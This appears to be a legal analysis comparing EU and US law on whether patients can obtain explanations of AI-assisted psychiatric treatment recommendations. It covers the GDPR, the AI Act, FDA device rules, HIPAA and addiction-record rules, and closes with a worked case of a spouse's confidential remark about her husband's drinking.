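The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them significantly. For health data, the exceptions to this right require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

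A clinical decision-support system leaves the decision to a clinician, so these two rights usually don't apply to it. But a clinician's signature alone doesn't take a tool outside Article 22. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the human to have the authority and competence to change the result, and to actually consider it.

In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, according to the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A patient whose psychiatrist almost always prescribes the software's first choice could make the same argument. In Ryan and colleagues' experiment, many physicians changed their minds to follow the tool, which would give the argument some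 support. However, a doctor who changes her mind after thinking about advice has still made a decision, and it is unsettled how the court's test applies to treatment tools.

Even when a human makes the decision, Article 15 lets a patient see the data a clinic holds about her and learn who received it. If the data came from someone else, she can ask for any available information about the source. She can therefore check the inputs to a recommendation even if she has no right to know how the software combined them.

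These articles have not changed as of December 2026, but the EU is negotiating amendments to the GDPR. The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, but an early draft by the member states dropped that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and they want to keep the current definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and the two sides can negotiate a final text only after that.

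### What an explanation must contain

The main ruling on this question is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's software had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

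An expert for the Austrian court thought she needed her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges behind those values. He also wanted her to have a list of scores the same rule had produced over the surrounding year, so that she could check the company's account.

The Court of Justice held instead that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. But a company can't refuse to explain because its system is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

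That is a counterfactual explanation, and the one for the woman in the two-drug example might well satisfy the Court. A SHAP chart without any text probably wouldn't, because few patients could understand it. Post hoc explanations could also fail to meet the "actually applied" requirement, because they may not match what the model did. The Court did not discuss these methods, so later cases could treat them differently.

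### Trade secrets and other people's data

EU law protects secret information as a trade secret if its secrecy gives it commercial value and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model's weights could easily qualify. Austrian law normally denied people access to their data when granting it would reveal a trade secret.

The Court held that a country can't settle the matter in advance like this. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. It can allow full or partial disclosure, but it should not leave her with no information.

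The same procedure applies when an explanation contains other people's personal data. It resembles the closed examination of training records that Grant and Wischik discussed. A vendor therefore can't cite other patients' privacy to avoid giving any explanation at all. A patient also needs more than distrust of the vendor to demand those patients' records.

The ruling concerns automated decisions, so a patient whose psychiatrist made the decision can't rely on it directly to learn the software's logic. But the ruling makes it harder for a vendor to argue that trade secrecy always comes first.

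### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the software itself. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. European device law requires this assessment for most software that informs treatment decisions, so a tool for choosing antidepressants would normally be high-risk.

The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, document how the system works and test its accuracy. Under Article 13, the system must be transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that a human can override it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These duties could improve the information a psychiatrist gets, but they don't entitle her patient to an explanation.

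*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted in July, postponed the duties for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. For the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and some public services, the duties now start on 2 December 2027. A tool already on sale before the duties start for its category is exempt until its design changes significantly. A tool meant for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed.

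The content of the duties could also change. Parliament had wanted to leave every regulated product mainly to its own sector's laws, but the final text did this only for machinery, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Medical devices therefore stay under the Act, but by August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's duties it can limit because device law already gives equal protection.

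Two of the July changes affect the companies that handle explanations. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the maker of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies a component, such as a language model. The agreement must give the maker the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act.

The other change, Article 4a, lets companies and hospitals use sensitive data to look for bias if artificial or anonymised data would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. They may not pass it to anyone else under this provision, so a hospital can't use Article 4a to send psychiatric records to an outside auditor.

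### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 looks more useful to patients at first. The official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This applies even if a human made the decision, as long as it was based on the AI's output and significantly affected them.

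Article 86 covers only uses listed in Annex III, and choosing an antidepressant isn't one of them. The list includes setting prices for health insurance, deciding who is eligible for public healthcare and sorting emergency patients by urgency. A patient could therefore have a right to an explanation when his health insurer charges him more because of an AI score, but not when software helps to choose his antidepressant.

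It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the provision's starting date, and the July regulation did not postpone it. But the rules that determine which Annex III systems count as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a company could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until then.

### When American software counts as a medical device

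American device law gives vendors a reason to explain their software to clinicians. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts decision software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as brain recordings;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines;
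- it supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them.

The two-drug software, with its short rule, could meet all four conditions. Software that recommends a drug from an EEG would fail the first condition, however clear the explanation of its output. A display designed for patients is not exempt, because the third condition concerns professionals.

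The fourth condition is the hardest to apply. The FDA's 2026 guidance recommends giving clinicians an explanation, but it doesn't have to let them reproduce the calculation. A vendor with a neural network could therefore argue that a good summary is enough, but a psychiatrist can't independently review a recommendation if she can't tell why the system ranked one drug first. The FDA also thinks clinicians have too little time for such a review in emergencies, which could affect some suicide alerts.

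The guidance replaced a 2022 version and is somewhat more lenient. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Guidance describes the agency's current thinking and does not bind the courts.

Vendors usually decide whether their own software qualifies for the exemption, and exempt software reaches clinics without FDA review. The exemption makes sense if clinicians check the software's reasons. The experiments with prescribers give little evidence that they catch bad advice this way, so the exemption may replace one safeguard with a weaker one.

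### What American record systems must disclose

A separate federal rule, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), covers government-certified electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified systems to avoid losing some Medicare payments. Since January 2025, a developer that supplies a predictive tool with its certified system has had to give users 31 kinds of information about the tool. These include who funded its development, what it is intended for, how the developer chose the training data and how well it performed in outside tests.

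The funding item would have been useful in a case like Practice Fusion. The rule covers the system in general, so a developer can comply without revealing anything about an individual patient. Developers also don't have to disclose the model's weights, so they can keep most trade secrets.

The rule has two large gaps. If a hospital buys its tool from a company other than the one that makes its record system, the record system must have space for the same information, but the rule doesn't require the tool's seller to supply it. And the information is for the hospital's users, so a patient can't demand it.

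In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a deregulation package called HTI-5, arguing that they burdened developers without enough benefit. A hospital about to buy a tool should check whether that change has become final. It can also require the same disclosures in its contract, which would protect it either way.

### American privacy rules for vendors and therapy notes

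The privacy rule under HIPAA, the American health privacy law of 1996, applies to most clinics and hospitals. A clinic can send patient records to a software vendor without asking the patient, but first needs a contract that limits what the vendor may do with them. The vendor becomes a "business associate" and has legal duties of its own. A cloud company that stores encrypted records is also a business associate, even if it can't read them.

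The clinic must also limit what it sends to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The rule makes an exception for disclosures to another health professional for treatment, but a software company isn't a health professional. If the two-drug software needs three numbers, the clinic would find it hard to justify sending the whole record. It is less clear how much a language model needs to write a good explanation, and a vendor has an interest in asking for more.

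HIPAA protects psychotherapy notes more strongly than other health records. It defines them narrowly, as notes that a mental health professional makes about what was said in a counselling session and keeps separate from the rest of the record. Prescriptions, test results and summaries of diagnosis, symptoms or treatment plans don't count. In most cases a hospital needs the patient's written authorisation before anyone but the therapist who wrote the notes uses them, so it should not let software search them for reasons to put in an explanation.

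If a therapist copies "overdose in March" from her separate psychotherapy notes into the main record, HIPAA protects the copy only as ordinary medical information, without the extra protection it gives the notes. AI note-taking tools that write directly into the main record may mean that no separate notes exist to receive that protection.

State law can be stricter than HIPAA, and several states have special rules for mental health records. A national vendor may therefore have to handle the same sentence in a patient's record differently from one state to another.

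### Records of addiction treatment

Another set of federal rules, 42 CFR Part 2, protects records from addiction treatment programmes that receive federal support. Congress wanted people to seek treatment without fearing that their records would lead to prosecution. Whether the rules apply depends on where the record came from, not on its subject. If the woman in the two-drug example tells an ordinary psychiatric clinic that she drinks 28 units a week, Part 2 doesn't normally protect the clinic's record of it, but it does protect a letter from her addiction programme containing the same figure.

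The health department revised Part 2 in 2024, and programmes had to comply by 16 February 2026. A patient can now sign one consent for all future treatment, payment and healthcare operations. A clinic that receives records under such a consent can mostly pass them on as HIPAA allows. But nobody may use them against the patient in court or other legal proceedings unless she consents separately or a court issues a special order. Session notes that counsellors keep separately also need their own consent from the patient.

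This restriction would also cover an explanation if the software took "alcohol dependence" from the programme's letter. The clinic can comply only if it knows where the fact came from. A bar chart labelled "alcohol" doesn't show the source, which is another reason to record it for each input.

### A relative's remark and a cloud vendor

Suppose a man with a PHQ-9 score of 16 has never attempted suicide and tells his psychiatrist that he drinks 8 units of alcohol a week. His wife tells the psychiatrist in confidence that he drinks 30, and the psychiatrist enters 30 into software that recommends one of two drugs. A cloud vendor runs the software and writes the explanation of its recommendation. The software estimates his chance of stopping the drug at 40% for drug A and 35% for drug B, so it recommends B. If the psychiatrist had entered 8, the estimates would have been 25% and 31%, and the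 software would have recommended A. The man asks why he got B.

| | EU | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| His own answers | Must disclose | Must disclose |
| The figure of 30 units | Must weigh his rights against his wife's | May withhold if the clinic promised her confidentiality and the figure would reveal her |
| The reason for the recommendation | A clear right only if the software in effect decided | Only if the record already contains it |
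| The vendor's name | Must disclose if he asks | No general duty |
| The vendor's formula | Not in full; an authority or court settles disputes over trade secrets | No duty to the patient |

In the EU, the patient's right to an explanation depends first on who made the decision. If the psychiatrist considered the alternatives and chose B herself, he has no clear right to the software's logic. He can still ask for the data about him, including the 30 units, and where they came from. The clinic has to weigh this request against his wife's privacy and safety. It can't refuse the whole request because of one remark, and should give him everything that doesn't expose her. National laws can add limits, so the answer may differ between countries.

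If the psychiatrist just accepted the software's choice, the patient has a much stronger claim to an explanation. But the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested would expose his wife as a source. If he reported drinking 8 units and learns that he would have been given Drug A had he drunk fewer than 21, he can infer that someone gave the clinic a higher figure. If the clinic withholds the disputed information, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires it to give that information to the data protection authority or a court. The ruling doesn't settle whether the clinic must do this every time it withholds something or only after the patient complains. Sending every remark like the wife's to an authority would also let more strangers see it.

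In the US, patients have a right to see the records a clinic uses to make decisions about them, including those the vendor holds. The clinic doesn't have to write a new explanation, but if the vendor has stored one, it probably belongs to those records and the patient can ask for it. Storing explanations therefore lets patients see more, but it also increases the amount of data that could be stolen.

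Under HIPAA (45 CFR 164.524), a clinic may withhold information that it got from someone other than a health professional under a promise of confidentiality, if showing it would probably reveal the source. This exception can cover his wife's remark, and he can't demand that another professional review a refusal made on this ground. Without such a promise, the clinic can withhold the remark only on other grounds, such as a professional's judgement that disclosure would probably cause her substantial harm. He could then ask another professional to review the decision. The psychiatrist should therefore record what she promised his wife.

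Even a lawful refusal can expose his wife. HIPAA requires a denial to be in writing and to state its basis, and he can infer from a letter citing "information given in confidence" that somebody talked. The GDPR also normally requires reasons for a refusal, but Article 23 lets national laws keep a restriction secret where revealing it would defeat its purpose. The numbers can also expose her. If he knows the formula, he can work out from the 40% that the clinic entered about 30 units. If he knows only the rule, he can still infer from the prescription for drug B that the figure was above 21.

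The patient may also be unable to correct a false figure. The GDPR lets people have inaccurate data corrected, but he can hardly dispute a number he hasn't seen. HIPAA allows a clinic to refuse to correct any information that it may lawfully withhold. If his wife exaggerated, he could be given the wrong drug and have no legal way to find out.

The vendor needs the number 30 but doesn't need to know that it came from the patient's wife. Both the GDPR and HIPAA require the clinic to limit what it sends and to have a contract with the vendor. If the vendor's language model writes to the patient directly, local law may add duties. California, for example, requires a notice that AI wrote a clinical message unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. That review would also let the psychiatrist remove the remark before the patient reads the message.

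Neither set of rules allows the clinic to invent a reason. The psychiatrist could tell him that she can't share everything she considered, but she shouldn't say that his PHQ-9 score led to drug B, because it had no effect on the choice. Her best option may be to ask him about his drinking again, without mentioning his wife, and to offer a blood test that can detect heavy drinking. If he then gives a higher figure himself, she can enter it and explain the recommendation in full.
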